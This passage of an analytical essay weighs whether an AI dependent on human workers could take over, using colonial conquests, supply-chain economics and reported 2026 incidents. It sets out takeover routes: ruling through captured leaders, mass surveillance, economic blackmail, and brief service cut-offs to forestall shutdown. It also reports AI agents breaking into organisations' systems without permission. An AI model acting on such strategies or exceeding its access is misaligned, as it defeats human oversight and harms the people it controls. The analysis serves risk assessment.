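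A commenter on that talk, citing the book *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, pointed out that Mexico was divided among rival peoples who wanted allies against one another, and especially against the strongest local power. The Tlaxcalans had been thinking of rebelling against the Aztecs when Cortés took shelter in their city, and they may well have thought they were using him.

The written record tends to hide this. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that the conquerors' accounts present an exploitative conquest as a just war and make the native population seem childlike. We should therefore be suspicious of any version that credits the conquest entirely to a few cunning Spaniards.

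These corrections make the conquests less impressive as feats of a few hundred men, but a closer parallel to an AI takeover. An AI would also appear among governments and companies that were already rivals, and many of them would want its help. Kokotajlo imagined a war between people with AI advisers and people without them. The side with advisers wins, but by the end the advisers have become the real rulers and use the people who obey them to put down everyone else.

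### Ruling people whose work you need

The period after the fighting is more relevant to dependence. At first, the Spanish in Mexico did not speak the local languages. According to the commenter, they left most local rulers in place and took over existing systems of tribute and forced labour. They treated the Tlaxcalans better than they treated other peoples. Another commenter noted that the Spanish government spent very little on its American colonies and received so much money from them that prices rose across Europe.

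A few Spanish newcomers thus lived for generations off the work of a population they could not have replaced. Needing this labour did not stop them from ruling, and it gave them a reason to continue, since the labour was much of what they had come for. Patel mentioned that the British East India Company expanded in a similar way, by siding with one Indian kingdom against another.

But the Spanish were far from secure. Cortés took the Aztec emperor hostage and tried to govern through him, but the city rebelled. About 15 months after landing, the Spanish had to fight their way out with heavy losses. In Peru they ruled through Manco Inca, who escaped and started a revolt. He wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the capital, and his followers lost heart. The Spanish did not fully control Peru until 1572, some 40 years after Pizarro arrived. According to the commenter,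 the last native rebellion against European control in Mexico ended in 1933.

The captive emperor is the most useful example for thinking about AI advisers. Cortés controlled the emperor, but he controlled the city only as long as its people obeyed the emperor. An AI that gained control of a president or a company's directors would have the same problem, because people would still have to carry out their orders. An automated army would remove much of that problem, but an AI that already had one would no longer be a good example of an AI that depends on people.

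### How workers could resist

An AI would also lack some advantages that the conquerors had. The Spanish and Portuguese could live on local food, while an AI's hardware would need spare parts. Their home countries sent reinforcements, though never close to their full strength. Kokotajlo added that Cortés and Pizarro may have gained their audiences with emperors partly because they claimed to represent a powerful state. An AI would have no home country to keep making chips for it if its workers stopped work everywhere.

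The workers could strike or run away. They could also lock the AI out of a power station and run it by hand, if the station's design still allowed that. Or they could stay at their posts and do the work badly, which may be the hardest kind of resistance to stop. Suppose only a dozen engineers know which settings prevent a fault in a chip-making machine. If the fault keeps coming back, an AI that lacks their knowledge can't easily tell sabotage from bad luck. Lee's hope that people would refuse to take orders from an AI through an earpiece is more realistic if they have this kind of leverage.

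Patel, like Winter-Levy, brought up the American failures in Vietnam and Afghanistan. Shulman answered that American forces could destroy any fixed position, but law, ethics and concern for their reputation held them back, so they could not suppress violence by individuals. He thought AI would be overwhelmingly strong at suppressing such violence, because it could watch everyone through the cameras and microphones in billions of phones. Once an AI had military control of a territory, he saw no hope for an insurgency. If AI needed 20 million workers, Karnofsky's 300 million copies would allow 15 to be assigned to each worker.

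Constant surveillance would make open revolt extremely dangerous, but it would be less useful for getting careful work out of an unwilling expert. An AI would first have to establish that an engineer was working slowly on purpose, and if it killed her for it, it would lose a worker it needed. The phones and networks used for surveillance also need repairs, so the AI would need some of its workers to maintain the system it used to watch the rest.

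Workers would have trouble organising a strike, since anyone who stopped work alone would take a great risk. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that whether a group acts can depend on one person. His example was a riot, but the same reasoning applies to a strike. Suppose one worker in a group of 100 will strike alone, a second will join once one person is on strike, a third once two are, and so on. Everybody ends up on strike. If the second worker instead waits for two people, and the other 99 are as willing as before, the first worker strikes alone.

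An AI that knew its workers well might prevent a general strike by buying off one of them. But its rule could also end suddenly. In Granovetter's example, 99 people in a group may still be at work, yet all of them would stop if one were slightly braver. Neither the AI nor the workers could be sure how close they were to a general strike, because people under surveillance have good reason to hide whether they would join one.

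### From millions of workers to thousands

These problems shrink as AI needs fewer people. Cotra said in Cotra and Lee that anyone assessing the threat should care a great deal whether AI needs a million humans, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. Once it needs only thousands or hundreds, a small number of coerced people or willing defectors could make a takeover possible.

The table shows what share of the world's roughly five billion working-age people would have to cooperate, if anyone could do the jobs.

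| People AI needs | Share who would have to cooperate |
|---|---|
| 20 million | 1 in 250 |
| 1 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 5 million |

An AI that needed 20 million workers would need the cooperation of whole industries in many countries, and it would probably have to control their governments. If it needed only 1,000, a company, a criminal gang or a cult might be enough. At least one person in 500,000 would probably work for even a very bad cause at a good wage, particularly if most of the workers didn't know what the cause was.

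But the total number matters less if particular people are hard to replace. Suppose an AI needs all of 1,000 specific experts, and each has a 1 per cent chance of refusing. If their decisions are independent, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If anyone could do the work, the AI would only have to recruit about ten extra people to replace those who refused. So if AI learned to coach untrained workers through these jobs, workers could lose most of the leverage they get from being able to refuse, even if their number stayed the same.

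If Lee is right that AI will keep needing people at mines and repair sites all over the world, it would have to recruit or guard small groups at many sites, under different governments. That would be much harder than controlling one compound, although scattered workers would also find it harder to organise a strike.

### What the need for workers protects

An AI trying to outlast humanity has to keep its human workers alive for as long as it needs them. This makes human extinction less likely in the meantime, but gives most people much less protection. Suppose the AI needed 20 million workers, and each of them needed five other people to grow food, provide medical care and so on. It would then need 120 million people, or about 1.5 per cent of humanity. The true number is probably much higher, because chip factories and power grids rely on suppliers that a small economy might not be able to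 support. Nobody has a good estimate, but the AI might have no practical reason to keep everyone else alive.

Even this protection could end before robots had taken over most jobs. Patel said that colonisers usually wanted to keep a conquered population alive because much of a region's value lay in its people. Shulman said that an AI could do without people if it had a few remote sites with enough equipment to rebuild industry gradually. The equipment could be much less efficient than today's factories, as long as it made new parts faster than the old ones wore out. The AI would then lose only some temporary labour by killing everyone. Shulman called rebuilding industry this way a very extreme technological demand, because today's supply chains are huge. It is essentially the closure problem that the NASA group studied.

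AI's need for workers also gives people some bargaining power. An AI that wanted skilled and careful work might have to pay well, keep hospitals open and leave communities largely alone. Workers could demand limits on the number of robots, or insist that power stations keep manual controls. They would have to make these demands early, because every robot they helped build would make them easier to replace.

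To bargain, the workers would also have to know that the AI needed them. An AI that ruled by open threats would reveal this to them. An AI in Agent-5's position would not have to threaten anyone, and the people repairing its power stations would think they were working for their usual employer.

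## Does power come from a large share of output or from control of critical inputs?

According to step 3 of the optimistic argument, an AI that still needed human workers could take over only if it already produced a large share of the world's output. If so, AI's share of the economy could serve as an alarm, because an AI that produced a few per cent of world output would be too weak to seize power. But a supplier with a small share of output may control a critical input, which is a good or service that others cannot replace quickly. Whoever controls such an input can do harm out of proportion to its price. Card-payment companies, for example, earn a tiny part of national income, but many shops would struggle to open without them.

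### What half of world output would be enough for

An actor with more than half of world output could probably win a war by outproducing everyone else. The United States built about 300,000 military aircraft during the Second World War, roughly four times as many as Japan. Under the earlier contest formula, a lead of 60 to 40 in strength can be close to decisive.

A commenter on *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* set an upper bound on the resources a takeover needs. If an AI with resources worth more than half of world GDP could conquer the world by direct military force, a takeover can't require more than that. This bound doesn't depend on guesses about how persuasive AI is or about particular weaknesses in human society.

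A takeover might need far less. The commenter suggested working down from the upper bound according to how many routes to power don't involve economic growth. A lower bound was harder to find, though the commenter noted that nobody has yet taken over the world by persuasion. Kokotajlo doubted that anyone could forecast world output accurately enough for this, because output depends on how capable AI becomes. He preferred to list the skills that could take the world past the point of no return and look for a way to measure each one.

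Even the upper bound is valid only if the actor controls the output. In Christiano's growth model, AI ends up producing more than half of everything, but it may do that work for owners who decide what to make and who gets it. Output measured in money can also leave out what matters in a war. A country might earn 60 per cent of the world's income from software, films and medicines and still have to buy steel and explosives from other countries, which could refuse to sell.

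### Why prices understate importance

The economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that, in an efficient economy, a small change in one industry's productivity changes total output in proportion to the industry's sales:

d log *Y* = *λ* × d log *A*.

Here *Y* is total output, *A* is the industry's productivity, and *λ* is its sales divided by GDP. If electricity companies' sales equal 4 per cent of GDP and their productivity falls by 1 per cent, the country loses about 0.04 per cent of its output. Hulten's theorem holds for almost any supply chain, because firms keep buying an input until another dollar's worth of it adds only a dollar to what they produce. The price therefore reflects what the last unit is worth.

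The first units of an input may be worth much more than the last. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) compares electricity with the retailer Walmart. Each had sales of roughly 4 per cent of US GDP, so by Hulten's theorem a small disruption to either should do the same harm. A large disruption to electricity would do far more harm than one to Walmart, whose customers could go to another shop. The paper shows that the damage from a large disruption depends on things that don't matter for a small one, such as how easily producers can replace the input and whether workers and machines can move to other jobs.

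We can see how much replaceability matters with a standard production function. Hold all other inputs fixed, let *x* be the amount of the critical input compared with its usual level, and let *s* be its usual share of costs. Compared with its usual level, output is

*Y* = [(1 − *s*) + *s* × *x*^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*)]^(*σ*/(*σ* − 1)).

The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how readily producers can replace one input with others. At an elasticity of 0.5, the inner exponent is −1. Halving an input with a 4 per cent share makes the bracket 0.96 + 0.04 × 2 = 1.04, so output falls to 1/1.04, or about 96 per cent of its usual level. At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes *Y* = *x*ˢ. At zero, producers need the inputs in fixed proportions, so halving any one of them halves output.

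| Elasticity (*σ*) | Output lost if 1% of the input disappears | If 10% disappears | If half disappears | If 80% disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 3.8% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 0.04% | 0.7% | 29% | 71% |

Hulten's theorem is accurate for a 1 per cent loss of an input at every elasticity of substitution. But if half the input is lost, the damage is more than ten times as large at an elasticity of 0.1 as at an elasticity of 1.

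Extra supply of a critical input raises output much less than lost supply reduces it. At an elasticity of 0.1, doubling the input raises output by less than half a per cent. Baqaee and Farhi make the same point about electricity in *Research Agenda*.

If half of the input disappeared from a competitive market at an elasticity of 0.1, buyers would also bid up the price of the rest until it took about 96 per cent of all spending. Its share had been only 4 per cent because it was plentiful. AI services could have a small share of the economy for the same reason, since companies can copy software cheaply and competition pushes prices down towards the cost of running it. A government that watched that share would learn what the last unit of AI work was worth, but not what would happen if AI systems stopped working.

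An elasticity of 0.1 is not an extreme assumption. Baqaee and Farhi cite studies that found elasticities well below 1, and sometimes close to zero, in how firms combine materials, parts and labour over a few years or less. But buyers can usually switch easily between firms in the same industry, so a hostile supplier gets much more power from controlling a whole industry than from controlling one company.

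Real shocks have mostly been smaller than the worst cases in the table. Baqaee and Farhi estimated that the oil shocks of the 1970s, some of the best-known supply disruptions in history, reduced world output by 0.61 per cent, almost three times the 0.23 per cent that Hulten's theorem implies. Most of the world's oil kept flowing throughout, and a partial loss does far less damage than a nearly complete one.

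*Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026) gives another reason for concern about small industries. In its model, firms carry debt and have incomplete information about shocks. Hulten's theorem can then fail even for a small shock, so an industry with a small share of sales can do significant harm.

### Before anyone can adjust

In the first weeks of a shortage, firms often can't rearrange production as well as the production function assumes. A carmaker that lacks one cheap chip cannot use more steel instead, and it may have nowhere else to buy the chip.

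Elliott and Jackson (2025), in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks*, separately modelled the period before anyone adjusts to a disruption. In their example, productivity falls by 5 per cent in a $500 billion chip market. Once everyone has adjusted, chips cost about 5 per cent more to make, a loss of about $25 billion. Before anyone adjusts, a 5 per cent shortage can stop production of 5 per cent of all goods that need chips. Those goods are worth about $5 trillion in total, so the loss is about $250 billion, ten times as much.

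The larger figure is an upper bound. An economy reaches it when, for example, all producers of some good need the same input and the shortage affects every source. The loss is smaller if some firms have another supplier or a different design. Rising prices also reduce the loss over time by directing the scarce chips to the products that need them most.

Evidence from Japan fits this account. Elliott and Jackson cite estimates that the 2011 earthquake lowered national growth by 0.47 percentage points. Effects inside the damaged area accounted for less than 0.1 points, and the rest arose because factories elsewhere lost suppliers and customers. Studies of this and other disasters suggest that firms find it very hard to replace inputs within a quarter and somewhat easier within a year.

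The economist Larry Summers once imagined a country losing its telephones or its power. He joked that if it lost 80 per cent of its electricity, some economists would explain that it couldn't have lost more than 3 per cent of its economy. At an elasticity of 0.1, the formula gives a loss of 71 per cent.

### When damage becomes leverage

Being able to harm someone doesn't always mean being able to control them. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman explained how trade can give one country power over another. His immediate concern was Nazi Germany's pressure on its neighbours. In 1938 more than half of Bulgaria's trade was with Germany, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 per cent of Germany's. If trade between them had stopped, Bulgaria would have lost most of its foreign market and Germany would have lost very little.

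*Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) contrasts Hirschman with Adam Smith. Smith thought free trade would run through so many small channels that nobody would need to worry about losing one, while Hirschman thought dangerous imbalances could arise even under free trade.

The economists David Yang and Ernest Liu tested some of Hirschman's predictions. According to Harvard's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025), they found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than expected for the size of its economy. The US result is hard to explain by share of output alone.

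Clayton and colleagues assume that the target of a threat gives in only if obeying would cost it less than the punishment. If losing an input would cost a country $50 billion, the threat of cutting it off can't by itself win a concession that the country values at $60 billion. This limits what an AI could gain through economic blackmail. Few governments would hand over permanent control of their country to avoid a recession, provided they understood that this was the choice. But they might well agree to postpone an inspection or keep a suspect data centre open, and a series of such concessions could add up to a great deal.

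Power also depends on how much carrying out a threat would hurt the side making it. Elliott and Jackson measure one country's power over another by how much damage it can do for each unit of damage to its own industries. The best industry to use as a weapon is small at home and essential abroad, and they give Chinese rare-earth metals and magnets as an example.

Some power comes from a position in a network. In 2018 the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran that applied to foreign companies with no presence in the United States. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains why such companies might obey. Businesses tend to join whichever network most others already use, so money and information end up passing through a few hubs. One is SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments.

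Farrell and Newman identified two ways a state can use a hub. It can watch what passes through, which they called the panopticon effect, or cut others off, which they called the chokepoint effect. To do either, a state needs legal authority over the hub and suitable institutions at home. The United States and its allies could use SWIFT in both ways as long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States could collect information without its allies' consent, but it lacked the domestic institutions to make companies cut other countries off.

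Other political scientists think dependence is usually mutual. Joseph Nye argued that states with entangled economies are less likely to attack each other, because an attacker would also hurt itself. Farrell and Newman answered that the networks have become more centralised and that individual companies find it very hard to leave them. The argument matters for AI because AI systems and people would each depend on things the other controlled.

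### Four cases

Rare earths are metals used in powerful magnets for cars, wind turbines and weapons. In 2010 China mined about 97 per cent of the world's supply, in a market worth only a few billion dollars a year. It cut its export quota by about 40 per cent that year. In September, during a dispute over Japan's arrest of a Chinese fishing captain, Japanese importers reported that shipments had stopped. By the middle of 2011, some prices had risen more than tenfold.

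Buyers then found ways to use less, smugglers got round the quotas, and companies opened or reopened mines in Australia and the United States. Most of the price rise disappeared within a few years. By 2020 China's share of mining had fallen to around 60 per cent.

But China still did about 90 per cent of rare-earth refining and magnet-making. In April 2025 it responded to American tariffs by requiring licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Its magnet exports in May were about three quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week, and Suzuki suspended production of one of its cars. The US Geological Survey estimates that the United States spent only about $170 million on imported rare-earth compounds and metals in 2024.

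China's controls on magnet exports won it concessions from the United States. During the summer, the United States lifted its restrictions on exports of chip-design software, and magnet shipments recovered. In October China announced much wider controls, then suspended them after the United States agreed to suspend one of its own export rules for a year.

Buyers had 15 years to prepare after the 2010 episode, but many stopped when prices fell, and the company that had reopened the main American mine went bankrupt in 2015. A country can therefore know about a dangerous dependence for years and keep it because the alternative costs more.

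In March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, Germans argued about whether they could live without Russian energy. The head of the chemical company BASF asked whether they wanted to destroy their entire economy. *What if?*, by Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, forecast that doing so would reduce GDP by between 0.5 and 3 per cent, compared with the 4.5 per cent fall during the pandemic in 2020.

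In *The Power of Substitution*, Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023) compared the forecasts with what happened. Russia had supplied 55 per cent of Germany's gas in 2021, and gas had provided 26.7 per cent of Germany's primary energy. Russia cut off the supply in the summer of 2022. They found that Germany reduced its gas use by about 20 per cent, with industry using 26 per cent less and households 17 per cent less. The economy shrank mildly for one quarter that winter and then stagnated. Energy-intensive industries produced much less, but total industrial production fell only slightly.

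The predictions of economic collapse in Germany were wrong, but GDP understates the loss. German real wages fell further in 2022 than in any year since records began in 1950. Geerolf also argued, in *The "Baqaee-Farhi approach" and a Russian gas embargo*, that the methods behind the reassuring forecasts were strongly biased towards finding small effects.

Germany managed partly because it could buy gas from other countries, so it cut its use by only a fifth after losing more than half its supply. It also had several months between the invasion and the final cut-off to fill its storage. A country that lost a service from every supplier at once, without notice, would have neither advantage.

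Moll and colleagues thought Germany's experience held lessons for a conflict over Taiwan, because market economies adapt better than people expect. But Taiwan makes close to 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, according to a figure Elliott and Jackson cite. Other countries had gas to sell to Germany, but nobody has spare factories for these chips, and a new one takes years to build.

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips and chip-making machines since October 2022. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the finest chip patterns, and it has never delivered one to China. Clayton and colleagues point out that the threat of withholding such goods is powerful only to the extent that China can't obtain or make close substitutes. In 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a fairly advanced chip that a Chinese factory had made with older machines. Reuters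 reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of a machine for printing the finest patterns, though it had not yet made a working chip. The controls have limited China's access for years, but they have also given it a strong reason to find or make substitutes.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million computers. Microsoft estimated that this was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike's revenue was only about $3 billion a year.

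CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many crashed machines could not receive the correction. Someone had to restart each one and delete a file, often in person. After six days, about 97 per cent of CrowdStrike's Windows software was running again. The small number of affected computers caused so much trouble because they did jobs such as checking in passengers, which airlines could not quickly do another way.

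The four cases differ most in how long customers needed to find a substitute. Suppose the loss of some input stops a fifth of a country's output. The country loses about half a per cent of a year's output if it can replace the input in ten days, and 40 per cent if replacing it takes two years. The supplier's share of the economy may be the same either way.

None of these events gave a supplier control over its customers. Russia lost its largest gas market without ending German support for Ukraine. China obtained trade concessions, and CrowdStrike had to apologise. Control of a critical input has therefore been a way to do damage and win bargains, but it probably wouldn't bring about a takeover without something else, such as military force or influence over officials.

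### What AI systems and people could each withhold

People still run most of the services modern economies depend on. But if AI systems took over more of that work, people and AI systems would each control things the other needed. The table gives rough judgements of how a stand-off between them might go, assuming AI systems ran the services in the first four rows.

| What one side could withhold | Who would control it | How soon the other side would suffer | How the other side could replace it |
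|---|---|---|---|
| Software and updates | AI | Minutes to days | Restore old versions, or do the work by hand if anyone still can |
| Cloud services | AI | Minutes to hours | Move the data to other computers, over weeks or longer |
| Logistics | AI | Days, as shops and factories run out | Plan deliveries by hand, at first very badly |
| Finance | AI | Hours | Use cash and written credit for simple purchases |
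| Electricity | People | Minutes to days | Find another supplier, or build generators |
| New chips and spare parts | People | Months to years | Build the factories, over many years |
| Physical access to computers | People | As soon as someone reaches the switch | Use guards or robots |

AIs could do a lot of damage quickly by withholding the services they run. Running those services would also let them watch the people who depend on them, which is known as the panopticon effect. An AI that handled payments, messages and deliveries could see which officials were meeting, what an army was buying and where engineers were moving spare parts. It could then withhold a service when that would do the most harm.

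Companies would find these services harder to replace over time. A port that automated its planning last year can call back its planners. Ten years later, the planners may have retired, the old software may no longer run, and the new cranes may have no manual controls. AI's share of the port's costs might have fallen over the same years because the software became cheaper.

Still, AI systems would have this power only if most of them stopped serving people at about the same time. If one company's AI refused to route ships, customers could switch to a competitor's. Leverage would therefore require control of the whole service, through either one dominant AI or the kind of correlated failure that Christiano described, in which many systems turn against people together.

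People also have strong leverage over AI through their control of electricity and advanced chips, though each has a different weakness. Cutting the electricity would stop a data centre almost at once, but thousands of companies under many governments sell it. An AI that lost its supply in one country might run in another, so the threat would work only if those governments acted together. Advanced chips come from a handful of factories, so their supply is much easier to control. But AI systems could keep running for years on the chips they already had, so withholding new ones would mainly slow their growth.

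Physical access may be the most valuable critical input. Repairs after the CrowdStrike outage depended on people who could walk up to an unresponsive machine and restart it. An AI without many robots would have trouble stopping people from doing this at thousands of sites. But people would hesitate to shut down data centres that also ran hospitals and water systems.

### Why a cut-off would also endanger the AI

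An AI that stopped all payments would soon disrupt the supplies its own data centres need. Fuel companies would not know whether they would be paid, so deliveries to power stations would become irregular. Repair crews would stay at home to look after their families, and makers of pumps and transformers would run out of parts. The data centres would then start to lose power and cooling, and even workers who had no wish to resist would be unable to keep the machines running.

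The outcome would depend on how long each side could hold out. Suppose people needed 30 days to set up another way of paying for essentials, and the power stations could run for 20 days without deliveries. The AI would lose its electricity ten days before people recovered, so carrying out the threat would destroy it. If it had its own solar farm, a year's supply of spare parts and robots to fit them, it could outlast the people. Its share of world output would be almost the same in both cases. A government trying to measure AI's leverage should therefore estimate how long each side could last without the other.

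An AI might try to hurt only the people who opposed it. Software and payments are easy to cut off one customer at a time, so it could freeze a hostile ministry's accounts and leave power stations and chip factories alone. That would greatly reduce the damage to itself. But it would need to know its own supply chain extremely well, because a factory it depended on might buy a cheap part from a small firm the AI had just ruined. Human governments have struggled to trace such links in their own economies.

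The two sides would also weigh losses differently. A government would care about every death in a blackout, while a misaligned AI might care only about losses that threatened its machines or plans. People might therefore give in first even if the AI was closer to failing. But people who believed that giving in meant losing control for good would have reason to accept enormous losses. Much would depend on whether the AI demanded something small enough to seem less harmful than the blackout.

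A short cut-off could be enough if its purpose was to prevent people from responding to something else. If officials couldn't communicate or move money for ten days, an AI might have time to seize weapons or replace the leaders who would have ordered a shutdown. A country that could restore its services within two weeks would be well protected against years of blackmail, but much less so against a coup.

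An AI that expected to need its leverage later would also have a reason not to threaten anyone. Clayton and colleagues note that threats weaken when targets expect them, because companies start producing the input at home. Offers of help change companies' behaviour much less. Customers who fear a supplier keep stocks, train their own staff and pay for a second source. After years of cheap and reliable service from AI, few companies would keep paying for planners and manual controls they never used.

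## Would people notice in time, and could they still act?

Step 4 of the optimistic argument requires AI's growing independence and share of production to be visible as well as gradual. When a port dismisses its last human planners, the staff know and a journalist could easily find out, but perhaps nobody knows how many other ports have done the same, or whether any of them could still run without AI. Step 5 requires people to be able to respond before the point of no return. Events in 2026 provide some evidence on both requirements.

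### Who can see what

Public statistics cover the whole economy but would probably show changes late. They can include the number of robots and the amount of electricity used, but not whether the AI systems directing the robots still do what their owners want.

AI companies know much more than the public does. OpenAI argued in *Research acceleration* (2026) that the public needs to understand how AI is driving research inside the companies, as well as hear about particular risks and incidents. But the companies mostly decide what to publish, and they may fail to notice some developments themselves.

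Outside evaluators can check some of this, on terms the companies agree to. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They were escorted on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the visit ended. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose anything it removed.

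Such visits can still reveal things that don't show up in growth figures. Anthropic invited METR to review its internal data and interview its staff. METR estimated in the autumn that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought help from AI was a large part of the reason, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

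Governments could demand access instead of waiting to be offered it. In the United States, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still asking Congress at the end of November to make testing mandatory and let the government halt dangerous projects. Officials may not be sure what has happened on their own websites. The research laboratory Transluce reported that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), apparently OpenAI's, had tried and failed to break into the US Department of Education's site. OpenAI didn't confirm this, and the department had found no sign that its site or databases were affected, according to Inc. Russia.

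### How long the incidents of 2026 took to come out

Several AI companies admitted in 2026 that their systems had entered other organisations' computers without permission or done other things online that they shouldn't have. The table gives dates for four cases.

| Case | What happened | When | When the developer learned | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company's systems during a security test. | 8–13 July | 20 July | 16 July (the break-in), 21 July (OpenAI's role) |
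| Australian Medicare portal | OpenAI's agents apparently overstepped their limits on a government health website. | Unclear | Apparently by 26 September | Unclear |
| Anthropic | Its Claude models broke into three organisations during security tests. | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |
| Google | Its Gemini model broke into three companies during a security test. | May | Unclear | 18 September |

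Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, itself detected the intruder. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* dates the start of the attack to 12 days earlier. OpenAI told the public the day after its discovery, so nearly all of the delay came from OpenAI not knowing that its agents were involved. It has since conceded that warning signs in the weeks before the attack could have led it to respond earlier.

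Anthropic found its models' break-ins by reviewing 141,000 past test runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reported that the tests went back to April. Evidence of the earliest break-in could therefore have been in Anthropic's records for more than three months.

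Google disclosed its case about four months after the event, following questions from the Wall Street Journal. We don't know when Google found out, so we can't say how much of the delay came from failing to notice the event and how much from failing to disclose it. Meta's disclosure of a similar break-in in August also followed a journalist's report.

We can't calculate a delay for the Medicare case. Zahn reports in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* that four Australian government bodies were among those OpenAI had notified by 26 September. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) reported the wider review on 2 October.

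These cases show that a developer can take weeks or months to learn what its own systems have done. They probably understate the typical delay, because the list includes only incidents that somebody has discovered and omits any from April that are still undiscovered.

The incidents are much weaker evidence about whether a large industrial change could stay hidden. Anyone building robot factories needs land, grid connections, machine tools and thousands of tons of steel. Neighbours would see the buildings, and suppliers would see the orders. It would be much harder to see who really controlled the factories. In Shulman's account of a takeover, companies continue to build robots in the open for AI systems that have already stopped serving them. The incidents are better evidence about whether such a change of control could stay hidden, although none of the AI systems involved is known to have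 been trying to take power.

A delay matters more when the number of robots is growing faster. By the end of a four-month delay, there would be 26 per cent more robots if their number doubles every year, 59 per cent more if it doubles every six months, and more than 100,000 times as many with the weekly doubling that Davidson and MacAskill discussed. Delays like those of 2026 would be tolerable in an ordinary robot boom, but any warning about microscopic machines would come far too late.

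### Pauses by companies, refusals by governments

People did act on some of what they saw. Right after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped using its most advanced models in its research clusters for work that let them execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited form of code execution, then reviewed the rest of the work piece by piece. OpenAI said meeting its new security standards was very expensive and delayed its research.

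*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 28 July 2026) reported that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had asked the US government for tools to slow AI development if necessary. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it intended to release. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported that OpenAI's largest planned training run also remained on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

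In September, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported him. Two days later, President Trump rejected the idea and told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, described Congress as divided and inactive, and thought significant safety laws were unlikely before a major incident. White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, found policymakers in other countries divided too.

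On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their tasks on US government websites during the summer. Hours later, it paused training of its newest models, according to The Insider's *OpenAI приостановила обучение новых ИИ-моделей после серии инцидентов*. Within days it also called off the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers were worried about unauthorised behaviour.

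That week, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information about AI threats. But Trump thought the fears were exaggerated, and he said the United States would not slow down while it had a substantial lead over China.

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October, less than a week after announcing the pause, and cut off internet access while training its most advanced models, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*.

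On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said no particular incident had caused the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continued.

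Amodei also asked Congress to stop companies from using their latest models to train new ones for 60 to 90 days. Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, growing public concern and sweeping Democratic victories in the midterm elections had made safety laws more likely.

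The record is more encouraging than many pessimists might have predicted. Companies gave up time and money after incidents that had done limited damage, and Anthropic did so without a new incident prompting it. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, although they had fallen the week before.

But all these measures were voluntary, and the pauses were short. Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it in a six-week delay unless its rivals slowed down too. He also said US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable.

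The delays also dealt mainly with the security and behaviour of particular models. None reduced how much businesses and governments rely on AI. Reducing that reliance would require thousands of organisations to act.

In June, Amodei wrote that early AI policy was at least a year behind the technology. If development is now twice as fast as a year ago, a government that stays one year behind is missing twice as much progress as it was then.

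### Losing influence in full view

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over the world slowly and visibly. This could happen even if no AI deceived anyone and AI systems did not work together to gain power.

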